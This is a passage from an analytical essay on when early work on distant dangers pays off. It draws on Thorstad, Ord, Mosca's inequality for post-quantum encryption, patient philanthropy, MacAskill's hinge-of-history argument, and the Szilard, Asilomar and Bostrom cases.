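The first part is always less than *fv*. The second is the added chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of a safe future. Cutting this century's 20 percent risk by 1 percent, which gained 0.01*v* before, now gains:

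| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.16*v* | 0.09*v* | 0.04*v* | 0.01*v* | 0.01*v* |
| 0.1% | 1.6*v* | 0.83*v* | 0.28*v* | 0.04*v* | 0.01*v* |
| 0.01% | 16*v* | 8.2*v* | 2.7*v* | 0.3*v* | 0.01*v* |

The gain is large only if the danger passes quickly and the later risk is tiny. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20 percent chance of dying each day. It makes sense to spend heavily on surviving if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

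Thorstad accepts that a short dangerous period would rescue the case for reducing risk, but doubts the reasons for expecting one. Sagan and Toby Ord hoped that humanity would become wiser, which Thorstad finds too vague to justify expecting such a large fall in risk. For instance, greater unity might make governments care about everyone instead of only their own citizens. But India and China each contain more than a sixth of the world's people, so reducing risk would become less than six times as important to them. Even for the United States, with about 4 percent, it would become only about 25 times as important.

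Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that as people get richer, they should spend a growing share of their income on safety, because extra consumption adds less to their well-being and they have more to lose in a catastrophe. In his model, risk rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety, and under some conditions it eventually shrinks toward zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments but objects that the main risks come from new technology rather than consumption. Safety research can create dangers too, since a system that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one toward it. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, although each country would prefer others to pay.

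Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes. But Ord estimated the existential risk from all natural causes at only 1 in 10,000 over the next century, compared with a total risk of 1 in 6. A hostile superintelligence that had conquered Earth would probably conquer a small settlement on Mars too. Settlements many light years away might give real protection, but establishing them would take many millennia.

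These are good reasons not to assume that risk will fall, but they don't justify ruling it out, and even a modest chance has a large effect on the average. If there is a 1 percent chance that the danger ends in two centuries and leaves a risk of 0.01 percent, that possibility alone contributes 0.16*v*, or 16 times the gain under constant risk. A 1 percent chance is far higher than Tarsney's one in a million. However, 0.01 percent is Ord's estimate of the natural risk alone, so this future would have to be almost free of man-made dangers.

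Thorstad sets aside the argument that AI could end the danger by giving a single authority the ability to manage every other risk. This version of the argument matters most for early work on AI. Such an arrangement would also be a form of lock-in, and the authority that prevented extinction could keep people under a terrible government for just as long.

### Not knowing whether the effect is good

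The models so far have assumed that the work helps, but *p* is a difference between two probabilities, so it can be negative. In 1903, the philosopher G. E. Moore wrote that no rational person would be guided by a forecast reaching more than a few centuries ahead. Philosophers now call this problem cluelessness.

James Lenman gave a well-known example in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). A bandit in what is now Germany spares a pregnant woman around 100 BC, and Adolf Hitler is one of her distant descendants. The bandit could not have known this. Almost any action can change who meets whom and which children they have, so its unforeseen effects may be far larger than the intended ones. Lenman concluded that if the rightness of an action depends on all its consequences, people have almost no idea which actions are right.

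A common reply is that the unknown effects cancel out. The woman's descendants were as likely to include someone who would prevent a war as someone who would start one, so the bandit had no reason to expect harm from sparing her. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves accepted this reply for simple cases, where there is no more reason to expect one hidden effect than its opposite. She argued that it fails in complex cases, where there are specific reasons to expect each and no clear way to weigh them. For example, giving money to prevent malaria saves children, but it may also change the size of the population, with good and bad effects long afterwards.

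Early work on a dangerous technology is a complex case because it may lead to safeguards but may also attract people who want to build the technology. OpenAI's founders started the company in 2015 partly because they worried about AI safety, and its products later intensified the race to build more powerful systems. We can't assume that the good and bad effects of that decision are equally likely, and it is very hard to say which are larger.

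Suppose some work changes the future by an amount *G*, for the better with probability *q* and for the worse otherwise. Its expected value is (2*q* − 1) × *G*. If *q* is 0.51, that is 0.02*G*, which is still huge if *G* is astronomical. But if the evidence only shows that *q* is between 0.45 and 0.55, the expected value could be anything from −0.1*G* to 0.1*G*. A larger *G* widens this range without showing whether the expected value is positive or negative.

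Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) explores what follows if a rational person can have a range of probabilities like this instead of a single number. Under the rule it considers, an option is wrong only if some other option is better on every probability in the range. Few options are wrong by this standard once distant effects are included, so the rule may not even require a donor to prefer a highly effective malaria charity to one that grants wishes to sick children. Tarsney's model avoids this problem by assuming that a rational person has precise probabilities. A precise *q* always gives an answer, but tiny changes in that poorly supported number can reverse it.

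William MacAskill finds hope in the fact that people sometimes aim to benefit others but rarely aim to harm them. Persson and Savulescu reply that doing harm is so much easier than doing good that accidents will tend to be harmful, as will the side effects of people pursuing their own interests. This weakens the idea that unknown effects cancel out, but a general tendency shows little about any particular project.

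Cluelessness about distant effects is a weak argument for working on present-day problems instead, because saving lives now has unknown distant effects too. Anyone who sets all such effects aside needs a reason for ignoring what may be the largest consequences of the choice. Preventing extinction is probably the clearest case of a good distant effect, but even that depends on future lives being good on the whole. Tarsney's calculation leaves out changes in animal welfare, which could raise or lower its estimate. It is often much less clear whether general research on a distant technology will do good, so anyone defending it needs to explain who will use the results and why they will probably use them well.

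### Whether anyone can forecast such distant effects

The economists David Rhys Bernard and Eva Vivalt address the forecasting problem in *What Are the Prospects of Forecasting the Far Future?* There is very little evidence on forecasts that far ahead. The longest scored probability forecasts cover 25 years, and Tarsney knew of no collection of forecasts that look more than a century ahead. He adds that small differences in starting conditions can have large effects in complex systems, and that few people in history have correctly predicted the results of their own actions centuries later. Founders of family fortunes may be an exception, since they could reasonably expect to make their distant heirs richer.

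Forecasting the effect of an action is also harder than forecasting an event. The specialists who correctly identified future nuclear powers in the 1990s only had to predict what would happen. Someone who claims that a research programme will prevent a disaster must also predict what would happen without it, and nobody can observe both outcomes. Randomised trials can solve this problem over short periods. In Kenya, researchers followed people for about 20 years after a trial that gave some schoolchildren deworming pills earlier than others. That is exceptionally long for a study, but it is only about a fiftieth of the time before Tarsney's far future begins.

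Some lasting effects are easier to predict than others. To predict that human extinction would last, a forecaster needs to know only that no one would be left to have children and that a replacement species is unlikely to appear soon. Predicting that a law, a research field or a set of values will last requires knowing what many later generations will choose to keep.

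## When early work is worth more than later work

Even if a technology's effects could last for millions of years, that alone is not a reason to start work on it today, because somebody could do the same work ten years from now with better information. This possibility lowers *d*, the difference that an hour of work today makes, in the product that gives the value of that hour. Toby Ord has suggested that timing can raise or lower the value of some work tenfold.

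### Reasons to wait and reasons to start

The main reason to wait is that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see how likely it is, what form it will take and what would help. Ord called this nearsightedness in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He imagined someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. Part of that decade would be wasted if AI turned out not to be the greatest danger, if another part of AI mattered more, if ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or if a law would have done more good than technical work. Nobody could blame her for not foreseeing this, but she took a bigger risk than she had to.

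Four other effects favour starting early:

- Course setting: if a group is putting its effort into the wrong thing, it gains more by finding out in year 2 than in year 20.
- Self-improvement: a degree, a useful contact or a better-run office pays off for longer if it comes sooner, as long as it costs little to keep up.
- Growth: money invested at a few percent a year buys twice as much work after two or three decades. Recruiting can grow faster, and Ord thought an early hour of it could well produce a hundred later hours.
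- Serial depth: some work has to happen in order, as when builders finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. Extra people can't make up for a late start.

Ord was least sure about serial depth, because the business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most. He also warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.

He thought it quite plausible that specialised research done now is worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that early work on growth or direction is worth ten times as much as the same work later. He concluded that people should first build up resources such as money, skills, influence and supporters, which are useful whatever the danger turns out to be, and do more specialised research as the danger gets closer. He allowed for some early research, but mainly to find out whether a danger is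 real, to make the subject respectable among academics or to give a new movement something concrete to show.

Both tenfold figures are unmeasured guesses. The figure for growth also depends on how much time is left. If an hour of recruiting grows by 20 percent a year through the people it brings in, it becomes 100 hours after about 25 years but only 6 after ten. When Ord was writing, a survey of experts gave a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI, and 2050 among leading researchers, so he could expect to have 25 to 35 years. Someone who expects the technology in five years can expect little from recruiting and has much less reason to worry about nearsightedness.

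### A book that takes five years

Ord returned to the subject in *Broad Timelines*, his 2026 essay for Forethought, where he gives a median date of 2038 for transformative AI. He thinks people who work on AI risk already prepare heavily for an early arrival, perhaps too heavily, and neglect projects that need five years or more, such as founding a research field, finishing a doctorate or starting an organisation.

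His main example is a book. It takes about five years for a book to have a real effect, counting the time to plan it, find a publisher, write it, print it and wait for people to act on it. Ord sees about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives within those five years. If the book is worthless in that case, then

value that remains = 1 − chance of being too late = 1 − 0.2 = 0.8

A book more than 1.25 times as good as the best quick project is therefore still the better choice. When Ord began *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, he worried that AGI was too close, but he is now glad he wrote it. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it is still the best about half the time after allowing for the risk that it comes too late.

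The 80 percent figure depends on the forecast. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of AI that beats top experts arriving before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. On those odds, a book started today keeps at most 35 to 65 percent of its value, and probably much less, because it won't be out by 2028. The 80 percent figure also assumes that the book has its whole effect in year five. If the effect is spread evenly over the ten years after that, the book keeps about 60 percent of its value on Ord's forecast, since he thinks transformative AI is about as likely as not to have arrived by year twelve.

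Ord also gives a reason for doing direct work now. Far fewer people work on AI safety and governance today than will later, so each hour counts for more, and in some cases this outweighs the risk of finishing late. His 2014 paper had favoured leaving direct research until later. The two positions are more compatible than they seem, because the date is now closer and the newer essay is about what a whole community should add to its existing work.

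He still takes nearsightedness seriously. If the technology arrives in 2035, other politicians will be in power, other companies may lead, and the technical methods may be new. Large language models did not exist nine years before he wrote. Plans that depend on today's officials and firms therefore lose value faster than general ones.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Waiting brings better information, but it can also make a problem harder to fix. David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described this in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society can still change it easily, but nobody knows which changes it needs. By the time the harm is obvious, factories, jobs, laws and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. In the early 1900s, for example, lawmakers could easily have restricted motor cars, but a British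 royal commission thought the worst problem with them was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

The dilemma doesn't favour early or late work in general. Collingridge didn't expect forecasts to solve it, so he looked for ways to make later correction easier. He recommended reversible decisions, systems with some slack, and keeping more than one option open. Like Ord's general resources, these are useful even to someone who has guessed wrong about the problem.

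### Mosca's inequality

In encryption, people can work out whether it is time to start. Much of what protects messages, payments and software updates depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers find very hard. In 1994 the American mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could solve them. An attacker can copy encrypted data today and read it once such a machine exists, an approach known as "harvest now, decrypt later".

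Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, warned that systems meant to keep data secret for a long time must therefore change even sooner than others. Michele Mosca, a Canadian mathematician, had put the rule into a short formula. The change is already late if

*x* + *y* > *z*

where *x* is how many years the data must stay secret, *y* is how many years it takes to change the systems, and *z* is how many years remain until a code-breaking machine.

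Suppose an organisation's data must stay secret for 15 years, replacing its protection takes 10 years, and a machine that can break the current protection is 20 years away. If the organisation starts today, it sends its last badly protected message in year 10. That message must stay secret until year 25, but an attacker who kept a copy can read it in year 20. To avoid this, the organisation would have to finish by year 5, so it should have started five years ago. Starting today is still worthwhile, because each year of delay exposes another year of messages.

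How early an organization needs to change its encryption depends on how long its data must stay secret and how long its systems take to replace. According to *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026), payment-card data needs about 5 to 10 years of secrecy, and cloud systems that handle it can change within two years. The United States keeps some national-security information secret for 25, 50 or 75 years, and health data should stay private for the patient's lifetime. Equipment in factories and power grids can take 10 to 20 years or more to replace. For data that hospitals keep for 25 to 50 years, *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks* (2026) concludes that the deadline for changing encryption has already passed, and new encryption can't protect copies someone has already made.

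The formula treats *z* as known, which it isn't. In 2015 Mosca gave a one in seven chance that somebody would break RSA-2048, a common form of encryption, with a quantum computer by 2026, and an even chance by 2031. No such machine exists at the end of 2026, so the first estimate gets a Brier score of 0.02. *GAUGE* (2026) uses a probability, updated as news comes in, instead of a single date, and advises switching once that probability passes a threshold. Mosca's rule is the special case in which the date is certain. On this view, any official deadline implies a forecast. If a US agency uses the old encryption in 2035 to send information that must stay secret for 25 years, it is assuming that nobody will have the machine before 2060.

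Other methods lead to different recommendations. *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration* (2026) cites a comparison that attributes the differences to how each method models the arrival of a quantum computer, how heavily it discounts future losses, and whether it counts the harm when a thief copies the encrypted data or only once the thief can read it.

Encryption is an unusually good case for early work because nearsightedness hardly applies. Decades before anyone could build a quantum computer able to break them, Shor's result showed which codes would fail. Serial depth is also much greater than in Ord's business examples. The US standards agency, NIST, asked for replacement algorithms in 2016 and finished its first three standards in August 2024. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports that earlier changes of this kind took 10 to 20 years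 after the standard was ready. At that pace, the whole process would take 18 to 28 years, so the work had to start long before anyone could say when such a computer would arrive.

### The migration in December 2026

The United States set firmer deadlines in June 2026. Its most important civilian systems must use the new methods for exchanging secret keys by the end of 2030 and for digital signatures by the end of 2031. The rest should follow by 2035. A former chief information officer of the Department of Energy called the 2031 deadline "too late. Way too late", according to FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans*. In October NIST confirmed that it will discourage the old public-key methods after 2030 and disallow them after 2035.

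Preparation has been slow. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a report that month on whether 24 agencies had listed their vulnerable systems, worked out the cost of replacing them and tested the new encryption. None had done all three. MeriTalk's *GAO* reports that only one had a full list of its priority systems, and 18 said they lacked expertise in cryptography. FedScoop's *Work needed to fortify systems against quantum threats, watchdog says* notes that the audit ended in September 2025, so some agencies may have caught up since.

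Change is much faster where companies can update software remotely. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, says 73 percent of the human traffic reaching its network already has post-quantum encryption, according to Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances*. That figure covers only data in transit on one network, not old medical devices or the signatures that protect their software.

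Forecasts of when a quantum computer will be able to break current encryption still differ widely. The GAO report says experts see a low probability within ten years, while Google said in March 2026 that it could happen as soon as 2029, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Europol and US Spending Watchdog Sound the Alarm Over Quantum Threats*. Mondaq's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) puts mainstream estimates at 5 to 20 years. If data must stay secret for 15 years and replacing the encryption takes 10, the total of 25 years is longer than any estimate in that range, so the change is already late and nobody has to settle the forecast before acting.

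On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of NIST's new standards. A panel of 21 independent cryptographers found that the attack falls far short of breaking either one. NIST kept its standards but promised a faster timetable for retiring the old encryption, without giving dates, as Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports.

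The episode shows that people who prepare early can settle on a solution that later proves weaker than it looked. The panel and Britain's cybersecurity agency advised organisations to continue the migration, but to build systems that can swap one algorithm for another quickly. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* explains that this is hard when every device and program comes with its own encryption. An organisation that can swap algorithms has the kind of flexibility Collingridge wanted, and is better prepared even if the one it chose this year fails.

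### Overpopulation on Mars

In 2015, the computer scientist Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research project, made the best-known case for waiting. He said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars.

The comparison to overcrowding on Mars is stronger than it may sound. Nobody lives on Mars, so a planner today would have to guess how settlers will live, what they will want and who will govern them. Crowding would also build up slowly and visibly. A colony of 10,000 people growing by 2 percent a year would need about 350 years to reach 10 million. Those settlers would have far more warning, knowledge and reason to act than anyone on Earth does now, and today's planner has plenty of problems on Earth to work on instead. Some people extend the argument and would leave much of the work on AI's dangers to future AI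 systems.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, replied that people are investing heavily in building very capable AI. He thought a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there. Settlers could fix crowding after they noticed it, but they would need a supply of air before they arrived.

By Mosca's reasoning, waiting is safe if the warning will leave enough time to prepare. Crowding on Mars easily meets that condition, but AI might not, especially if research speeds up sharply near the end or if a mistake is hard to reverse. The warning for AI has also been shorter than many people expected. Shortly after Ng spoke, Grace's team surveyed researchers, whose combined estimate for the arrival of high-level machine intelligence was about 2061. Several prominent forecasters now expect something similar within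 a few years.

Ng's objection still holds against detailed plans for machines that nobody can describe yet. In 2015 it was far from clear which kind of AI system would succeed, and a safety method for the wrong kind might have been useless. The objection is much weaker against finding out how long preparation would take.

### Saving the money

People who accept that a distant danger matters may still do more good by saving their money for later. The economist Philip Trammell studied this in his work on the timing of philanthropy, often called patient philanthropy. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) summarises his basic model, in which the good that donors do at a given time depends on how much they spend, how quickly extra spending becomes less useful, and how good the opportunities are at that time.

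A fund that earns 5 percent a year after inflation grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If the world economy grows one percentage point more slowly than the fund, the fund's share of the economy still grows sevenfold. MacAskill argues that when the future may last billions of years, a delay of a few centuries loses only a tiny part of it.

For a small donor, whose spending doesn't use up the best opportunities, the comparison is simple. Let *i* be the yearly return and *r* the yearly chance that the fund is lost or that events make it useless. After *t* years, a dollar is worth on average

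(1 + *i*)^*t* × (1 − *r*)^*t*

dollars. Spending now is better only if a dollar does more than that many times as much good today as it would later. With a return of 5 percent, the required multiple is:

| Years of waiting | No risk of loss | 2% risk per year | 5% risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 11 | 4.2 | 0.9 |
| 200 | 17,000 | 300 | 0.6 |

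Growth that large requires both a long wait and a very safe fund. In 1790 Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, with instructions to invest it for 200 years. By 1990, after paying out part of the money halfway through, the funds held roughly $5 million and $2 million respectively. Even before adjusting for inflation, that is far below 17,000-fold growth.

Most of the table doesn't apply to a technology that will probably arrive within 20 years. If money can't influence the outcome after the technology arrives, waiting multiplies a donor's money by at most 2.7. Ord's tenfold advantage for early growth and course setting would easily outweigh that gain. But if early specific research carried a tenfold penalty, a donor who wanted to fund it could do up to about 27 times as much good by waiting. A shorter wait or any risk of losing the fund would reduce the benefit of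 waiting. Patient philanthropists and Ord therefore agree more than their labels suggest, and MacAskill even counts time spent recruiting other altruists as investment.

### Is the present unusually influential?

If opportunities will never be this good again, spending now would make sense whatever the interest rate. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought people today live at the "hinge of history". MacAskill tested a version of this claim that counts a time as influential if a unit of resources spent directly then can be expected to do a great deal of good. He found it quite unlikely that people alive today are among the very most influential people who will ever live.

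He started from a base rate. If there will be a trillion trillion people and nothing else distinguishes us, our chance of being among the million most influential is 1 in 10¹⁸. With only a hundred trillion people, it is 1 in 100 million. Raising that to 1 in 10 takes evidence that is about 10 million times as likely if we are in that group as if we are not. By comparison, a randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of significance gives a factor of about 3, and the arguments about extinction or AI takeover are informal.

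MacAskill also thought it more likely that people had reasoned badly than that they had been born at the decisive moment. Events close to us are easier to see, and people who want action on a danger have a motive to exaggerate it. He cites Li Si, an adviser in ancient China who urged the ruler of Qin to conquer his rivals because this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages". The example is less one-sided than MacAskill intended, because Qin did unify China in 221 BC and, although its dynasty collapsed about 15 years later, the idea of a single Chinese empire lasted two thousand years.

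His other argument is based on the growth of knowledge. In 1600 a well-educated European might believe that witches could summon storms and that straw produced mice. That person would have done far more good by passing money on to us than by spending it on the future as they understood it. The same seems true of 1970, when a few people had already written about dangers from AI but could do little about them. If knowledge keeps growing, later people should be better at spending money than we are. Suppose we have a 60 percent chance of choosing correctly and they will have an 80 percent chance. If a correct choice is worth 1, passing the money on is worth 0.2 more than spending it now, provided it reaches them and the choice is still open.

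Critics disputed both arguments. Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, also found important ambiguities in MacAskill's definition of influence. Ord suggested a different starting probability that makes early people more likely to be influential. MacAskill replied that this probability depends too much on which group of people one counts, and that it would imply the most influential people lived in the past.

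MacAskill accepts that the present is unusual in ways the base rate leaves out. Everyone still lives on one planet, so one group can affect the whole of civilisation. Growth is also too fast to last long. At 2 percent a year for 10,000 years, the economy would reach 10¹⁹ times its present size for every atom in the galaxy. He thinks that if the most influential time has at least a 10 percent chance of falling in a period of unusually fast growth, we should put at least a 10 percent chance on it falling in the next 10,000 years. Spread evenly across those 100 centuries, that gives this century a 1 in 1,000 chance, which is low but far higher than the base rate of 1 in 10¹⁸.

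Greg Lewis gave the most useful reply for someone planning work on a technology. Commenting on an earlier version of the argument, he argued that a donor only needs to compare the present with times that the donor's money can reach. MacAskill answered that we are still unlikely to be the most influential people of the next thousand years. But if the technology will settle the matter in 20 years, the relevant comparison is with those 20 years, and the number of people who may live in a million years hardly matters. MacAskill's point about knowledge still applies, because people can learn a great deal in 20 years.

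### Leo Szilard and nuclear secrecy

People who defend early work often cite Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who fled Nazi Germany. In London in 1933, more than five years before anyone knew of nuclear fission, he realised that if a neutron could split off two more neutrons from an atom, the process might repeat and release enormous energy. In 1934 he applied for a patent on the idea, and he persuaded the British government to keep it secret because it might lead to bombs thousands of times more powerful than existing ones.

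The early details were mostly wrong. Szilard's patent described reactions in beryllium and carbon that wouldn't have worked, and some of them needed particles that nobody had found. Leading British physicists were right to think the scheme unworkable. They also disliked patents and secrecy in science. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) quotes a 1935 letter in which Szilard proposed that nuclear physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only among themselves. In the letter, he predicted that many people would think it premature to act until it was too late, which is close to the dilemma Collingridge described 45 years later.

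When Szilard heard in January 1939 that uranium atoms could split, he saw at once what it might mean. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the work secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard then wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, saying he might later send a cable proposing secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, so Joliot's team assumed he had dropped the idea and published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

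In March, as German troops occupied Prague, Fermi accepted the majority's decision and asked a journal to hold back the Columbia results. Szilard's friends won support for withholding results from physicists in Britain and several American laboratories, but the French still refused. Joliot believed in open science, feared that competitors would publish first, and needed money for nuclear power, which seemed much closer than a bomb. Weart suggests that the French might have taken the proposal more seriously if it had come from Fermi or another famous scientist instead of two refugees with little standing. That supports Ord's view that influence is worth building early, since Szilard had the right idea in time but lacked the standing to get it adopted.

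Joliot's team soon published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, and several governments began weapons research as a result. But physicists outside Germany became much more secretive in 1940. That spring Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon could slow neutrons in a reactor, and this time they didn't publish. German physicists tested impure graphite, wrongly ruled out carbon, and turned to heavy water, which was scarce.

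Katja Grace studied the case for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she found that Szilard's patent neither kept the idea secret nor interested the military, whichever of these he intended. His other efforts probably slowed the German project on average, but that may not have mattered much, because Germany was already far behind for other reasons. His and Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt led to a government committee, but the committee doesn't seem to have caused the later rush to build the bomb.

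Szilard had worried about a German bomb, but Germany surrendered before anyone had a working one. In July 1945 he organised a petition against using the American bomb on Japan, but the United States used it anyway. Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, reviews a report that blames such failures on scientists' lack of power over the decision. Langosco accepts a weaker lesson, that anyone who wants to influence an institution needs to understand how it works.

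Szilard's thinking between 1933 and 1938 prepared him to act within days in 1939. But the measures that may have mattered came in 1939 and 1940, when he and others knew which element and which measurements were dangerous. This pattern fits Ord's account quite well.

### Asilomar, 1975

Biologists had more success getting their colleagues to stop. In 1971 the American biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that could cause tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg put off the experiment. By 1973 researchers could cut and join DNA from different species quite easily. The next year Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on the riskiest experiments, and as far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

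In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to restart most of the research with precautions matched to the danger, from ordinary laboratory care to sealed rooms. For some experiments they also wanted bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Roy Curtiss, a participant, took about a year to produce a suitable strain. The US National Institutes of Health based its 1976 rules on the meeting's conclusions and began to relax the rules a few years later, when the experiments had caused no known harm.

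The meeting gave biologists rules and safer bacteria, and probably helped them avoid stricter laws. It is much harder to tell whether it prevented an accident. The precautions may have worked so well that nobody noticed, or the experiments may never have been very dangerous, in which case the precautions mostly delayed research. The organisers also kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda. The Soviet Union was then secretly expanding a weapons programme that would use genetic engineering, and a voluntary agreement among university scientists could do nothing about it.

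Asilomar is weak evidence for thinking decades ahead, because the biologists were worried about experiments they could already do or would soon be able to do. It fits Collingridge's advice better. The biologists started with strict rules that were easy to loosen, at a time when only a few laboratories had to agree.

### How people chose these cases

Two cases are too few to show how often early work succeeds, and these two are not a random sample. MIRI chose Szilard because people had already cited him as a success, and it wanted to check whether the story was true. Grace describes *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* as part of an investigation into early efforts to avert predicted problems, and she also wrote a study of Asilomar for the same institute. This kind of search will find famous efforts much more easily than forgotten ones, though checking the details did make Szilard's success look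 smaller.

Both cases also involve scientists who worked in the field, understood the new work, and acted within about 12 years of the danger. The switch to post-quantum encryption covers a longer period, 32 years since Shor's result, but nobody yet knows whether it will be finished in time. Early work on the dangers of nanotechnology has had little visible effect so far. Ord (2022) compares the history of the atomic bomb to another traveller's account of a nearby land, which can warn of dangers but can't serve as a map.

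A fair count of early work would include preparations for things that never happened. NASA quarantined the crews of the first three Moon landings in case they had brought back lunar microbes. It found none and dropped the quarantine, and hardly anyone now mentions the episode when arguing about early work.

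## Choosing which questions to take up first

Someone who thinks early work on a distant technology is worthwhile still has to compare it with other uses of the same time. A philosopher who spends this year on the rights of digital minds can't spend it on free will, and a health official who plans for engineered viruses has less time for measles.

### A discovery moves an answer to an earlier date

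Bostrom made a well-known argument about this in the last chapter of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He began with a colleague's joke about the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, which is supposed to show that the winner could have done something important and didn't. Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends V*, urged fellow mathematicians to keep reading anyway, because the argument behind the joke is better than the joke. It goes roughly like this:

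1. If a question matters, somebody will probably answer it sooner or later.
2. A discovery therefore moves the answer from a later date to an earlier one, and its value is the value of having the answer during the years in between.
3. Those years can matter a great deal if people use the answer at once, or if it makes other urgent work possible. Otherwise they matter little.
4. Many questions in pure mathematics and philosophy have no urgent use, so an answer in 2060 would be about as good as an answer in 2030.
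5. Superintelligent machines, or people with enhanced minds, would answer these timeless questions better than anyone can now.
6. Some of the best minds should therefore leave them to those successors, and work on making it more likely that humanity will have capable successors at all.

If an answer is worth *u* for every year people have it, a discovery that brings it forward by *n* years is worth *n* × *u*. Proving a theorem 30 years early is worth 30*u*, but only 3*u* if AI would have proved it in three years. For some discoveries, *u* is so large that making them three years early is still worth a whole career. A vaccine that prevents 100,000 deaths a year, for example, saves 300,000 people if it arrives three years early.

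In a footnote, Bostrom said he didn't want everyone to give up pure mathematics or philosophy, and that it was probably very good for some people to follow their curiosity wherever it leads. He only wanted a few more of the most talented people to switch.

Haggstrom, a mathematician, mostly agreed, but noticed that this way of valuing discoveries gives odd results when two teams succeed together. On the same day, two groups announced proofs of Parisi's conjecture, which gives the average cost of the cheapest way to assign jobs to workers when the costs are random. Suppose nobody else would have proved it for ten years. By this measure, each proof is worth nothing because the other group had the answer anyway, yet together the two groups gained ten years. The puzzle is less serious for people deciding what to work on, since they don't know who else will succeed. If each group had given the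 other an even chance of failing, it could have expected its own proof to gain five years.

Haggstrom also considered the objection that the process of discovery matters more than the result, and that ordinary humans should go through it themselves. He felt something similar about chess, where he enjoyed games between champions far more than games between programs. But few people outside mathematics can enjoy a proof, so he thought this was a poor reason to ask taxpayers for money. A reader replied that theorems are a by-product of people trying to understand things. If so, people who wait for AI lose some of the understanding they would have gained by working on the problem, and the formula leaves out this loss.

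Another reader asked how anyone could know when the world will need a result. Google's original method of ranking web pages relied on the Perron–Frobenius theorem, which was then about 90 years old. The theorem could have been proved 50 years later without delaying Google, but not 200 years later. The reader thought the real discovery in such cases was a good new question, so AI would have to find interesting questions, which is different from proving the Riemann hypothesis on request.

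### Choosing among the urgent questions

An urgent question may still be a poor choice if nobody can do anything useful about it. *Superintelligence 29*, a summary from an online reading group that Katja Grace ran, describes two filters that Bostrom proposed. The work should be good in many different scenarios and on many moral views, and extra effort should make a real difference to the result. He thought that analysing strategy did well on both, as did building up a group of capable supporters and well-informed donors who can act on new information. Supporters and donors are also among the general resources Ord recommended building first.

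One member of the group objected that work which is good in many scenarios isn't always the best work on average. Suppose project A does 4 units of good whether advanced AI comes early or late, while project B does 20 units of good if it comes early and 10 units of harm if it comes late. At even odds, B averages 5 units, which is more than A's 4. The same member suggested that Bostrom's filter could be defended because people tend to overestimate the benefits of their own projects. If B's real benefit is 16 rather than 20, its average drops to 3, and A is better.

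Bostrom considers the search for crucial considerations the most important part of strategic analysis. These are ideas that would overturn earlier conclusions about where effort should go, for example by showing that a project does harm. During the Cold War, some strategists argued that fallout shelters could make nuclear war more likely, because a government that expected its people to survive might take more risks. For anyone promoting shelters, finding out whether this was true mattered more than designing a better shelter.

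Another member of the reading group pointed out that, to find such ideas, people have to look for arguments against the things they feel surest about, and many of those arguments will seem like crackpot theories. Whether one is worth checking depends on how much work it might save. If ten people plan to spend five years on a project, half a year of one person's time is 1 percent of the total. Spending that long on an objection is worthwhile if there is more than a 1 percent chance that it will show the project to be useless before it starts. Most crackpot theories fall below 1 percent, though a lower chance is enough if the project might do harm.

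### Philosophy that can't wait

One of Grace's readers completely disagreed with putting philosophy off. The reader argued that the hardest problems in *Superintelligence* are philosophical ones about what is valuable, and that the ideal would be to slow science down until philosophy caught up.

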